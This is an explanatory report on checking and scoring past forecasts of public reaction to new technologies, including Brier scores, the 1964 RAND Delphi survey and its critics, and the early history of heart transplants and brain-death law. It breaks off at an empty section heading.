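# How well past forecasts of public reaction to controversial new technologies held up

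## What a forecast of public reaction is and how to check one

A forecast of public reaction is a claim about how people will receive a technology that is new or has yet to arrive. Scientists, ethicists, companies, pollsters and journalists made many such claims about organ transplants, in vitro fertilisation (IVF), genetically modified food, cloning and embryonic stem cells. In 1974 James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, expected uproar over embryo transfer, the step in IVF that places a laboratory embryo in a womb. *From “Frankenstein” to Families*, a history of IVF, quotes him as saying, "All hell will break loose, politically and morally, all over the world." In August 1978, days after the first IVF birth, the polling company Gallup found 60% of Americans in favour of the procedure and 28% against, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*.

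The Gallup poll is not enough to show that Watson was wrong. It measured what Americans thought during four days of one summer, while he was predicting political and moral reactions around the world. Whether he was wrong depends on which reaction he meant, whose, and by when, and he didn't specify most of that.

### Four outcomes

"Public reaction" covers four separate outcomes. Approval is whether people tell pollsters that a technology is acceptable or right. Uptake is how many people use it, buy it or take part in it. Legal permission is whether law and public funding allow, restrict or forbid it. Organised opposition is sustained campaigns, boycotts or lawsuits against it, or party conflict over it.

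Suppose a British firm announces a contact lens that records whatever the wearer sees, and a critic writes that the public will reject it. Five years later, 60% of adults tell pollsters that the lens is unacceptable, but a quarter of adults own one. Parliament has banned it only in courtrooms and changing rooms, and the one group that campaigned against it folded after a year. The critic was right about approval, badly wrong about uptake, and mostly wrong about law and organised opposition, so people could make the forecast look right or wrong by choosing which result to cite.

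Real cases are just as mixed. In the United States, a majority approved of IVF while anti-abortion groups opposed it and the federal government did not fund the related research, according to The Conversation. Researchers who study wind farms and other energy projects have met the same problem. *Social acceptance on energy revisited* separates three processes of acceptance, each with its own actors, and concludes that public acceptance can never substitute for social acceptance as a whole.

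Even approval depends on the question asked. In 2024 Gallup found that Americans across the political spectrum favoured IVF but split over whether it is right to destroy embryos left over from it. A forecaster who had predicted "majority support for IVF" and another who had predicted "deep division over IVF" could both have cited that survey as evidence that they were right. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that small changes of wording can also move a poll result substantially. Approval also doesn't show what people would do themselves. In Kiefer's account of the 1978 poll, 60% favoured IVF and 53% said they would use it if they wanted a child and could not have one otherwise, and even the 53% figure measures intention rather than actual use.

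### Making a forecast checkable

A forecast that someone else can check has a named population, a date, a measurable event and a probability.

The population matters because "the public" may be all adults in one country, the patients who might use a treatment, or the voters in one party's primaries. The date matters because almost any warning comes true given enough time. *The New Abortion* (Fox and Ziegler, 2025) describes how American law and politics largely left IVF alone for half a century. That changed suddenly in 2024, and IVF has since been a flashpoint in the culture war, with court rulings on frozen embryos and rival federal proposals to restrict or promote it. A 1978 forecast that IVF would become a partisan fight would have been wrong for 46 years and then arguably right. The same forecast with a deadline of 1990 would have been false.

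To check whether a question describes a measurable event, the forecasting platform Metaculus uses a test that it credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert prediction. A question passes if a clairvoyant could look into the future and say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what "decline" meant. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* suggest breaking it into several exact questions, for instance whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

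The same treatment works on the critic of the recording lens. "The public will reject it" turns into four forecasts about Great Britain, all with a deadline five years after the launch:

- At least half of adults will answer "unacceptable" in a national poll with wording fixed in advance (80%).
- Fewer than one adult in ten will own a lens, according to an official household survey (80%).
- Parliament will ban its sale to the public (50%).
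- A single demonstration against it will draw 10,000 people, by police estimate (60%).

Critics leave out the percentages more often than any other part of a forecast. A person who says that a technology "could" provoke a backlash cannot be proved wrong, whether or not one occurs.

An exactly worded forecast question is easier to check, but it may not measure what people care about. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came, so the official answer was no. Similarly, a count of demonstrators could understate opposition to a technology whose opponents prefer lawsuits.

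### Scoring with the Brier score

Once a forecast has a probability and an outcome, the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who described it in 1950. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the gap. For several forecasts, take the average:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here p is the probability, o is the outcome and N is the number of forecasts. Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of a backlash that never comes scores 0.9² = 0.81, while one who gives a 60% chance scores 0.36. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* calls this forecaster the "perpetual fence-sitter". Squaring the error penalizes overconfidence heavily. If the backlash had come, the 90% forecaster would have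 scored 0.01 and the 60% forecaster 0.16. Forecasting 90% instead of 60% therefore improves the score by 0.15 if the backlash comes and worsens it by 0.45 if it doesn't.

The lens critic's four forecasts score 0.04 for approval, 0.64 for uptake, 0.25 for the ban and 0.36 for the demonstration. The average is about 0.32, worse than the 0.25 the critic would have scored by giving every outcome a 50% chance, even though the critic's central claim about opinion was correct.

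A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting. If a forecaster gives 90% to each of ten events and nine happen, that is the rate the forecaster predicted. The nine that happened score 0.01 each and the miss scores 0.81. The average is 0.09, a good result, but the miss would look terrible if a critic quoted it alone.

A score also needs a suitable baseline. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, uses 0.25, but that is easy to beat when the event is rare. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that someone who always states the correct base rate b can expect to score b(1 − b). If one new technology in ten met a lasting boycott, a person who knew nothing else and said "10%" each time would average 0.09. Superforecasters, people with an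 outstanding record in earlier tournaments, score 0.086 on a benchmark of mixed questions described in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds. The two figures come from different questions, so they can't be used to rank forecasters, but they show that a score well under 0.25 may reflect only knowledge of the base rate. Scores in older papers may be exactly double these, because Brier's original formula adds up the errors on "yes" and "no".

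### How old forecasts mislead

Most predictions about transplants or IVF survive as quotations, which are a biased sample. Suppose a hundred experts assess a new treatment. Ninety expect some grumbling, ten expect uproar, and only grumbling follows. Decades later, a writer looking for a good opening line will quote one of the ten, so the experts will be remembered for panic even though 90% of them were right. For example, Khan reproduces Watson's line in *Technology that brought down civilization* under the heading "The IVF Panic".

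Forgetting also skews the sample in the other direction. In Daedalus' *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), a journal issue in which a commission of American scholars considered the end of the century, the sociologist Daniel Bell remarked that people forget the predicted gadgets that never appeared, and that startling claims that come true soon seem ordinary. So nobody can correct the sample by assuming that experts were better, or worse, than their famous quotations. The remedy is to look for complete sets of forecasts, such as surveys that published every answer, and to use isolated quotations as evidence of what some people feared.

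"Can Social Predictions Be Evaluated?", an essay by the strategist Fred Charles Iklé in the same issue of Daedalus, discusses two further difficulties. One is that a prediction about people can change what they do, which Iklé noted may enhance or nullify the predicted event. In simple cases a forecaster can correct for this. The economist Herbert Simon had shown that a pollster who knows how many voters switch to the underdog at each published margin can work out which margin will still be true after publication. Iklé added that the data for such a correction are often missing.

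A scientist might warn that a new procedure will cause public outrage. If worried ministers then set up a licensing body and ban the most alarming uses, and the outrage never comes, the warning gets a poor Brier score. By Iklé's standard it may still have been excellent. He held that a "guiding prediction", one meant to help people choose a course of action, need not come true. It is better than a rival prediction if the people who followed it ended up with a future they preferred. The National Research Council took a similar view in 2010, when it counted a forecast as successful if the decisions based on it turned out better than they would have without it.

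This standard can excuse any failed forecast of trouble, because the forecaster can always say that the warning prevented it. Iklé himself conceded that it is often impossible to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Evidence can help a little. There should be some record that officials or companies acted because of the warning, and they should have acted before the calm that their action is supposed to explain. It helps most if a comparable country ignored the warning and had the trouble. A forecaster can also avoid the problem by making the forecast conditional, as in "If Parliament creates no regulator by 1985, there is a 70% chance of a boycott by 1990."

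People also remember moral objections as if they had been forecasts. Kiefer quotes Thomas Kelly, then general secretary of the National Conference of Catholic Bishops, who said in July 1978 that the ability to alter human reproduction did not give science the moral right to do so. Kelly was making a moral claim rather than predicting what Americans would think, so no poll could refute him. Predictions about the technology itself are a third kind of claim. A doctor who feared that IVF would produce abnormal babies was making a medical forecast, which people could check against birth records but not opinion surveys. One speaker may make all three kinds of claim in a single paragraph, and each needs its own check.

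One of Iklé's distinctions helps explain why moral objections to technologies get mixed up with forecasts, though he did not discuss such objections as such. He separated "data-prediction", which concerns relatively value-free facts, from "value-prediction", which concerns what those facts will mean to people at the time. His example was a perfume-maker who can calculate the boiling point of a new chemical quite well but has almost no idea how it will smell. Forecasters of public reaction often have the same difficulty. They may describe a procedure accurately but assume that their grandchildren will find it as shocking as they do. Iklé saw it as a general fault of predictions that they have today's preferences embedded in them. But he did not think that later contentment settles what is good. He observed that the inhabitants of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are happy, and that only the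 predictors and decision-makers of today dislike the place. A critic can therefore be wrong about whether people will come to accept a practice and still be right that they should not.

### Five cases and small numbers

This report draws its evidence from five technologies: organ transplantation, IVF, genetically modified food, human cloning and embryonic stem cells. They were chosen by hand because people recorded early predictions about the public, each technology provoked real controversy, and decades of polls, laws, sales or protests now exist to compare with the predictions. Technologies that came into use without controversy are missing, so the share of these five that met organised opposition cannot serve as a base rate for new technologies in general. All five are also biological. Three of them involve human embryos and drew some of the same opponents, so those three are not fully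 independent tests.

Even five fully independent cases would be far too few for fine comparisons. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, note that it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, because each event happens or fails to happen only once. If five events each have a true chance of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% every time gets a lower Brier score than one who says 60% only if at least four of the events happen. The probability of that is about 53%. It would take more than 300 questions for the gap between the two forecasters to reach two standard errors, the usual statistical standard. Luck still has a large effect at the sizes forecasting contests use. Entropic Thoughts' *Brier Score* estimates that a person whose true average score is 0.21 can score 0.16 over 30 questions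 by chance alone.

Counting each of the four outcomes separately, in several countries, would make the list longer without adding much information, since a law, a campaign and a poll in the same country influence one another. A ranking of forecasting methods based on these cases would mostly reflect luck. Large errors are easier to judge. We don't need statistics to see a problem when a method misses by a wide margin on two technologies for the same traceable reason.

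## The first expert surveys of the future, 1963 to 1972

The RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, surveyed 82 experts in 1963 and 1964 about the next fifty years. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) includes both the questions and the results, which avoids the bias of relying on famous quotations. Most of the questions were about inventions, weapons and space travel. The experts found it much harder to answer the few about whether, directly or indirectly, people would accept a new technology.

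### How the RAND survey worked

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without meeting. Between rounds, the organisers tell the experts how the group answered, and the experts may revise their answers. Keeping them apart is meant to stop a persuasive speaker or a visible majority from swaying the rest, and to let people change their minds without embarrassment.

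Gordon and Helmer set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. There was no panel on public opinion. They approached about 150 people, and 42 of the 82 who replied were RAND staff or consultants. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 per round. The science panel's rounds went as follows:

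1. The experts listed inventions and discoveries that they considered both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years. The organisers boiled these down to 49 items.
2. For each item, each expert divided 100 percentage points among a series of periods, according to when the event was likely to happen. From this the organisers worked out the year by which that expert gave the event a 50% chance.
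3. The organisers announced a consensus on 10 items and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 for further questions, reworded some of them, and asked experts who disagreed with the majority to say why.
4. The last questionnaire set out the majority opinion and the minority's reasons, and the experts gave their dates again.

If an expert saw a 20% chance of an event before 1975 and a further 30% chance between 1975 and 1985, their "50% year" was 1985. The organisers reported the median, or middle, of the panel's 50% years and the quartiles, which mark off the earliest and latest quarter of the answers. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988.

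### Personality drugs through the rounds

One of the 49 items was about drugs that change personality. Its wording and its date both changed a great deal:

| Round | Event, in short | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Popular use of personality-control drugs | 2050 | 1984 to 2050 |
| 3 | Widespread, socially accepted use of non-narcotic personality-control drugs | 2000 | 1980 to 2033 |
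| 4 | Widespread and "socially widely accepted" use of non-narcotic drugs, other than alcohol, to change personality in specific ways | 1983 | 1980 to 2000 |

The median date moved 67 years closer within months, even though the question had become stricter. The first version asked only about "popular use", while later versions also required approval. Drugs can't be both popular and approved before they are popular, so if the experts had understood the first version as written, the extra conditions should have left the date unchanged or pushed it back. Gordon and Helmer suspected that people had read the original question in different ways and that the sharper wording brought their answers together. They were less sure why the median had shifted, since the panel's membership had also changed between rounds.

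A minority of the experts thought the change would take fifty years or more, because research on personality drugs had barely begun and "negative social reaction will cause delays". This is one of the survey's few explicit forecasts of public hostility, and it got little discussion. The organisers later regretted that they had not pressed minorities harder for their reasons or given the other experts a proper chance to criticise them. In their sketch of the world in 1984, the organisers stated without qualification that personality drugs "will be widespread and widely accepted", although the panel had given this about an even chance by 1983 and a quarter of its members had put the date at 2000 or later.

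The words "socially widely accepted" are too vague for the item to pass the clairvoyant test, so both the majority and the minority could claim to have been right. The majority could point to Valium, a tranquilliser that went on sale in 1963 and was among the most prescribed drugs in America during the 1970s. The minority could reply that doctors prescribed it for anxiety, not to alter anyone's personality, and that Congress outlawed possession of LSD in 1968. If popular use of tranquillisers is enough, the event had already happened when the panel met, because they were popular in the 1950s. But if healthy people must take such drugs to change their character, and most of their neighbours must approve, it hadn't happened by 1983 and arguably still hasn't.

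*Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), a critique that RAND itself published, gives a similar example. If a survey asks when "mass information utilities" will become commonplace, one expert may think of printed books and answer with the sixteenth century, while another thinks of interactive computer services in homes across the industrial world and answers with a date after 2000. Some researchers had tried to avoid this problem by asking experts, years later, whether the forecasts had come true. Sackman objected that this only checks one set of opinions against another.

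Median dates are also hard to score, even when the event is clear. Each date marks a 50% chance, so we can't judge the panel's skill from a single item. With a long list, we could count how many events happened by their median dates, which should be about half if the panel was well calibrated. But that requires clear questions, and Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of theirs were ambiguous. They also admitted asking for a single date for developments that were bound to be gradual, as any change in social acceptance is.

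### Agreement and accuracy

The survey was good at producing agreement. When the organisers repeated a question, the gap between the quartiles of the answers typically shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. For the drug item, it fell from 66 years to 20. This agreement does not by itself show that the forecasts were becoming more accurate.

Sackman thought the Delphi panelists might only be moving toward one another's answers. He compared Delphi with an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif reported in 1936. People in a dark room look at a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because they have nothing to compare it with. Their estimates of the movement differ widely when they make them alone but soon converge when they hear one another's, although the light never moves.

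Another study he cites, by Douglas McGregor, is closer to forecasting. McGregor asked people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party in 1936. Among 246 people with no information, the middle half of the predictions ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. He then gave the same people past figures that were five times too high, and the middle half narrowed to between 160,000 and 180,000. A separate group of 376 people who saw the correct figures mostly predicted between 33,000 and 38,000. The false figures had brought the first group into close agreement on a number that was far too large, so a narrower range alone is no evidence of accuracy. This doesn't show that a Delphi panel's median is usually wrong, since the organisers feed back the panel's own answers and not false data.

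An earlier Delphi survey, published by Helmer in 1952, covered that year's American presidential election. According to Sackman, its seven panellists converged after four rounds on a win for Adlai Stevenson, who lost heavily to Dwight Eisenhower.

Sackman also doubted that expertise improved the forecasts much. For several years he had his graduate students put the 1964 survey's events in order, and their rankings typically correlated at about 0.70 with those of the original experts. But this was an informal classroom exercise, and the students had the advantage of answering some six years later. Better evidence comes from a 1972 study for Bell Canada, in which 25 housewives and 26 experts gave remarkably similar forecasts about communication services in the home. In a 1950 study of short-term social and technological predictions, the better-informed half of the participants were right 56%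 of the time and the others 50%, a difference that could easily be chance. If specialists have so small an advantage in general, they probably have even less in predicting what other people will find acceptable, which few engineers or biologists have studied.

Sackman concluded that companies and governments should stop using conventional Delphi surveys until experiments had shown that the method worked. By the time he wrote, organisations had published hundreds of these surveys. He conceded that he had suggested but not proved that most of their results were unreliable.

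Some of Delphi's defenders called it a tool, which doesn't need to be tested afresh at every use. Sackman replied that a questionnaire, unlike a ruler, does need this, because its results depend on how people administer it. Gordon and Helmer had already made a stronger argument. Governments have to plan decades ahead, so they will rely on somebody's intuition anyway, and most objections to Delphi apply even more to less systematic ways of consulting experts. Gordon and Helmer didn't claim that their forecasts were reliable and hoped only to reduce the number of surprises.

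Sackman's critique doesn't really answer that argument, because he chose not to compare Delphi systematically with its rivals. The direct comparisons he cites had mixed results. In a 1966 doctoral study, Delphi groups forecast 16 economic indicators better than groups that met in person, though Sackman complained that the meetings had rigid time limits and no chair. In a 1970 study, people who met face to face were substantially better than Delphi groups at estimating the work a software project would need. Both studies used quantities that could soon be measured, so they provide little evidence about forecasts of acceptance twenty years ahead.

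### Availability and acceptance

The drug item combined availability with acceptance, but by the fourth round a neighbouring item covered only feasibility. The organisers had changed it from "chemical control over heredity" to the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting some hereditary defects by modifying genes. The median answer was 2000, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1990 to 2010. In the same questionnaire, the organisers strengthened the acceptance condition on the drug item. Their chart then showed both items as dates on one scale, although the heredity date was for a technical achievement and the drug date was partly for a change in public attitudes.

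The population panel provides the best evidence that public acceptance of a technology is harder to forecast than its availability. Its members named acceptance of birth control, medical progress, and the food supply as the main influences on future population. Gordon and Helmer concluded from the spread of answers that acceptance of birth control was the least predictable of the three. The experts agreed far more about when birth control would be available. This fits Iklé's later distinction between data-prediction and value-prediction. A chemist can extrapolate from laboratory results to predict availability, but acceptance also depends on religion, law, and what people's friends are doing.

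The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), a report that James McCullough prepared for a House of Representatives subcommittee, asked who would have predicted such widespread acceptance of the contraceptive pill in so short a time. It asked the same about the rapid collapse of barriers to abortion. These questions were rhetorical, and McCullough did not count the forecasts that had been wrong. The population panel's answers are better evidence of what experts thought beforehand, and they show that the experts disagreed about acceptance rather than all expecting people to refuse.

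The panel expected a world population of about 5.1 billion in 2000, but the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. We can't attribute the whole error to misjudging how readily people would accept birth control, because the forecast also depended on food and medicine. The organisers wondered whether the panel would have stayed so optimistic if it had examined its reasons for another round or two.

The automation panel came closest to forecasting organised opposition. Almost all its members thought unemployment caused by automation was a very serious problem. A third expected social upheavals, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption. The panel's most highly rated measures included retraining and creating new kinds of jobs. The majority's forecast was sensibly conditional, but it had no date or definition of "severe", so it is almost as hard to score as the drug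 item.

### Transplanted and artificial organs

Two items on the science panel's list concerned organs. The chart is ordered by median date, and "new organs through transplanting or prosthesis" falls between new lightweight materials (1971) and reliable weather forecasts (1975). Implanted artificial organs made of plastic and electronic parts fall between the weather forecasts and the personality drugs (1983). In the sketch of 1984, both kinds of organ were to be "common practice".

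The transplant forecast was right, and if anything too cautious. Surgeons had transplanted kidneys successfully since 1954, which arguably fulfilled the forecast before the survey began, and they transplanted a human heart in 1967. Whether the forecast for artificial organs was right depends on what counts as an organ. Electronic heart pacemakers were already in use at the time of the survey, according to the fourth questionnaire, and were common by 1984, but whole artificial organs were not. The first artificial heart intended to be permanent, implanted in December 1982, kept its recipient alive for 112 days.

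The panel's forecasts about organs were still far more accurate than the survey's forecasts about space, which included a permanent Moon base by 1984. But the successes on organs were in forecasting technology. Although "common practice" implies some uptake, neither item covered whether families would agree to donate organs or whether the law would let surgeons take them.

### Who was alarmed in 1972

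McCullough's report to Congress covered artificial insemination, IVF, cloning and gene therapy, among other subjects. It found increasing criticism and concern, voiced most loudly by biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, but "not, as yet, in a concerted fashion" by the general public. McCullough thought this might be because the public did not understand the subject. He ruled out a lack of publicity, since the press had been writing about test-tube babies and carbon-copy humans.

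However, the covering letter of the same Congressional Research Service report refers to widespread public concern, and a later passage describes a public reaction to new advances that "appears almost to border on real fear". None of these passages is based on a poll. They are compatible if many people felt uneasy but few had organised in opposition.

Professionals and politicians actively debated cloning and the use of laboratory embryos. James Watson warned Congress about cloning in 1971, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg answered that lawmakers had more urgent dangers to deal with. An editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* called for a moratorium on placing laboratory embryos in women. The Senate voted unanimously for an advisory commission on health science and society, but the House did not take up the proposal. A forecaster who followed these debates would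 have learned much about what scientists feared but very little about what prospective patients wanted.

The report also made its own forecasts. It said that doctors were very near to implanting an externally fertilised egg, and the first IVF baby was born less than six years later. It passed on estimates that doctors might correct a single-gene defect within five to ten years, which proved too early. Its forecasts about the public were vaguer. It called it "certain" that worry about overpopulation would create pressure to evaluate techniques such as IVF, because it seemed odd to treat infertility while trying to slow population growth. The lasting opposition in the United States came instead from anti-abortion groups. The report also suggested that new genetic techniques might add to public resentment over unequal access to medical care. Most warnings of the time left out the possibility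 that people would be angry because they wanted a technology and couldn't get it.

McCullough had one recent case of a developing public reaction to observe, the heart transplant. The Congressional Research Service report stated that five years after the first transplant, the turmoil had "subsided somewhat" but the ethical issues remained unsolved.

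## Organ transplantation: from the first heart transplants to today

The turmoil that McCullough described began on 3 December 1967, when the surgeon Christiaan Barnard transplanted a human heart in Cape Town. His patient, Louis Washkansky, died 18 days later. The historian Ayesha Nathoo writes in the BBC's *The operation that took medicine into the media age* that newspapers had already hailed the operation as "historic" and "successful". Forty-seven teams around the world performed more than 100 heart transplants in 1968, and most of the patients soon died. Nobody had asked the RAND panel whether families would agree to donate organs, so surgeons, lawyers and politicians had to guess.

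### What people expected in 1968

The Houston heart surgeon Michael De Bakey wrote *Human cardiac transplantation* (1968) when four of the first five recipients of human hearts were dead. He expected the moral, legal and psychological implications to reach much further than the brief experience so far suggested. He warned that if doctors failed to resolve these issues themselves, they could "expect restrictions to be prescribed from without". Several hundred thousand Americans needed a full or partial replacement for a failing heart, if only temporarily, and his most exact forecast was that there would be several thousand acceptable donors. The number of donors depended partly on fatal accidents, since the best donors were healthy young people who had died suddenly, but the forecast also assumed that their families would have to consent.

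Senator Walter Mondale proposed a commission to study the social and ethical effects of medical research. A subcommittee held seven days of hearings on the proposal in March and April, published as the U.S. Senate's *National Commission on Health Science and Society* (1968). Barnard testified that a commission to control doctors would insult them, and that within a few years it would put American surgeons so far behind him that they could never catch up. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1968) feared instead that a commission with a year to write ethical guidelines would lock the country into "contemporary values" while attitudes were still changing. He asked the senators whether such a body, ten or twenty years earlier, would have helped or hurt the public's growing enlightenment about birth control and abortion. This was a forecast by analogy, although Lederberg did not say how far opinion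 would move or by when.

The best-publicised calls to stop came from other doctors. Time reported that three eminent cardiologists, including the incoming president of the American College of Cardiology, wanted a moratorium of at least three months. Barnard said he would ignore it. The college's outgoing president was arranging a conference of physicians, lawyers and theologians. Some surgeons imagined Mondale's commission ruling on every transplant. They seem to have worried more about Congress and their own colleagues than about the public.

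Later that year most of the world's transplant surgeons met in New York. One of them, James Hardy, had put a chimpanzee's heart into a dying man in 1964, which caused a public backlash that The Conversation describes as fierce. According to Time, he was the only speaker to urge caution about taking beating hearts from donors, and he said it might take a while to persuade some of the public that this was morally permissible. The immunologist Peter Medawar, whose research had helped explain why bodies reject grafts, told the same congress that transplantation would become ordinary clinical practice because people "would rather be alive than dead" (Dukeminier, 1970, *Supplying Organs for Transplantation*).

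There is much less evidence of what the public thought. Knutson (1968), in *Body transplants and ethical values*, questioned 305 graduate students of public health shortly before Barnard's operation and found that most accepted current practices but were cautious about changing them. Nearly half were physicians or nurses, so they were not typical of the public. Later writers often attribute to Gallup a January 1968 poll in which about 70% of Americans said they would donate their organs. Even if that figure is right, it measured only stated willingness, and almost none of the respondents had yet faced the decision.

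### Brain death

A surgeon can take a kidney from a living relative, or from a corpse soon after the heart has stopped. A heart deteriorates quickly without circulation, so the best donor was a person with a fatal head injury whose heart was still beating. Doctors call such a person brain-dead, which means that all functions of the brain have been irreversibly lost, including those of the brain stem, which controls breathing. Britain's definition requires only the loss of the brain stem's functions. A brain-dead person will never wake or breathe unaided, but a ventilator can supply oxygen for a while, which keeps the heart beating and the body warm.

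In 1967 American law treated a person with a heartbeat as alive, so a surgeon who removed a beating heart risked being accused of murder. Senators asked Barnard who had decided to switch off the respirator of his first donor, Denise Darvall, and when. He replied that his team had kept it running for two hours after the neurosurgeons declared her dead. In August 1968 a Harvard committee published criteria for diagnosing brain death, including no reflexes and no attempt to breathe. According to Time, the idea of taking a beating heart had shocked many surgeons only two months before the New York congress, but most of them accepted it there. These surgeons had patients waiting for hearts, so their change of mind was a poor guide to how the public would react.

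People often feared becoming a donor too soon. Sadler and Sadler (2018), in *50th Anniversary of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act*, recall two cartoons, one of a bumper sticker that read "Drive Slowly – Dr. Barnard May Be Watching" and one of a hospital bed with a sign saying that the patient was asleep and not an organ donor. An American television programme, Public Broadcast Laboratory, asked who decides that there is no hope for the donor. Official Catholic teaching was less of an obstacle than it would be for IVF. Pope Pius XII had said in 1957 that doctors should determine the moment of death.

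Nonetheless, people may support donation even when they aren't sure the donor is dead. *A scoping review of the perceptions of death* describes a 2015 survey that presented 1,096 Americans with the case of a patient in an irreversible coma and told them that removing the organs would cause death. About 71% thought donation should be legal anyway. The case was hypothetical and the patient had no chance of recovery, so the survey didn't test what people fear most, which is that a doctor will be wrong about the chances.

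### The American law

American lawyers began drafting a model law on organ donation before Barnard operated. Martinez, in *Uniform Anatomical Gift Act (1968)*, writes that a national body that drafts laws for the states to adopt or amend started the work in August 1967. The Act let adults donate their bodies or organs by signing a document, and let the next of kin decide if the dead person had not. The donor's own doctor, not the transplant team, had to determine the time of death, and the drafters deliberately left death undefined. They approved the final text in July 1968. Forty-one states adopted it or something very similar within eighteen months, and all fifty had by 1971.

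Sadler and Sadler, a doctor and a lawyer who helped with the drafting, attribute the law's adoption to public interest, the backing of the organisations concerned, and a design based on voluntary consent. It probably also helped that the states voted before any American scandal about a heart donor had taken hold, and that they didn't have to vote on a definition of death. The same national body approved its first model law on that question in 1978 and replaced it in 1980.

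Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor in Los Angeles, thought the Act would fail to supply enough organs. He objected that it put the wishes of the dead person and the relatives above the life of a patient who needed a kidney. It also required a signature and two witnesses for every donation. He preferred a system in which doctors could remove organs unless someone with a recognised interest objected. He warned that if organs stayed scarce, it might be hard to prevent people from buying them. In May 1968 a man had already advertised "any portion of body" for sale in a suburban newspaper.

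Dukeminier was right about the shortage. Better surgery has lengthened the waiting list, but weak consent rules also played a part. Hospitals were reluctant to act on the right to donate that the law had given individuals. *Problems in the identification of potential organ donors* (1984), a survey of all fifty states, found that surgeons in 47 still required the family's approval even when the dead person had signed a donor card.

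His warning about a market is harder to judge. Congress banned the sale of organs in 1984, after a doctor in Virginia proposed to broker kidneys. Iklé had this kind of case in mind when he wrote that a useful prediction need not come true, although the doctor's plan did more than the 1970 article to prompt the ban.

### The British halt

In February 1968, the MP Norman St John-Stevas asked the health minister how he would ensure that donors "are in fact dead" before surgeons operated on them (Hansard, 1968). The minister had just announced a conference on transplants, which produced a formula for certifying death from the state of the brain, with safeguards for dying patients who might become donors. According to *Considering Death* (2014), a history of the episode, this was the first such formula in the English-speaking world.

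It did not reassure people for long. On 29 May 1969, London newspapers reported that doctors had "switched off" the heart of a donor, Margaret Sinsbury, who had died at Guy's Hospital. Her heart was used in Britain's third heart transplant, and there was no fourth for almost ten years.

*Considering Death* attributes the halt to this case and to the fear that doctors were making donors dead. Park and English (2023), in *Follow Your Heart*, put more weight on the failure of the first British operations, ridicule in the press and the likely cost to the National Health Service. They date the official moratorium to 1973, well after surgeons had stopped. Poor survival was surely important, because surgeons in other countries were giving up too. Heart transplants worldwide fell from about 100 in 1968 to 18 in 1970. Denton Cooley, in *Transplant innovation and ethical challenges*, recalls that his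 longest-surviving early patient in Houston lived only two years.

But British kidney donations also fell sharply, Park and English report, even though kidney transplants were increasingly successful. The deaths of heart transplant patients don't explain that fall. Distrust of the doctors who cared for donors is a more natural explanation, because it would affect donations of every organ.

Roy Calne, who ran the kidney programme in Cambridge, feared that asking families for hearts would leave him with fewer kidneys. His colleague Terence English recalls that Calne even refused kidneys from donors whose families had also agreed to give the heart. English is not a neutral witness, since the two men quarrelled for years. But Calne's forecast had a recent precedent, because the fall in kidney donations had shown that trouble over one organ could reduce donations of another.

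English restarted heart transplants in 1979. His first patient died after 17 days, and the second, Keith Castle, lived for more than five years. The government still would not pay for a programme, so a local millionaire gave £300,000 to cover 1981 and 1982. The government began funding the programme in 1983, after a study found that the operation clearly lengthened and improved patients' lives.

Anyone who forecast in 1968 that the British would accept heart transplants would have seemed wrong for over a decade, largely because of an error about medicine. Forecasting public reaction required knowing which medical predictions to believe, and those were wrong in both directions. Barnard did not expect his patients to live five years, according to Science News' *50 years ago, a pessimistic view for heart transplants*, but more than half of recipients now live ten. At the 1968 congress, the surgeon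 Richard Lillehei said that pancreas transplants might be as common as kidney transplants in a few years, but they never came close.

### Japan and Denmark

Juro Wada performed Japan's first heart transplant in Sapporo in August 1968, and the patient lived for 83 days. Critics then asked whether the donor, a young man who had nearly drowned, was really dead when his heart was removed, and whether the recipient had needed a new heart. Wada was accused of murder, and the authorities took several years to clear him. Surgeons in Japan did not transplant another heart until 1999.

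That operation depended on a 1997 law that allowed surgeons to take organs from a brain-dead donor only if the donor had agreed in writing and the family did not object. In 2009 parliament loosened the rule so that, from 2010, families could consent when the dead person had left no instructions. Japan still has one of the lowest donation rates of any rich country.

Denmark's experience is a reason for caution about the common explanation that Japanese beliefs about death and the body caused the delay. Denmark was the last country in Europe to accept brain death as a legal criterion, and support for donation there was very low in the 1990s. *From motivation to acceptability* (Nordfalk, Olejaz and colleagues, 2016) reports that Danish support had become among the highest in Europe. Long resistance is therefore weak evidence that a public will still resist a decade later. Japan also had an early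 scandal, the Wada case, that the United States avoided. With so few countries to compare, nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Wada and how much to older beliefs.

### Supporting donation and signing up

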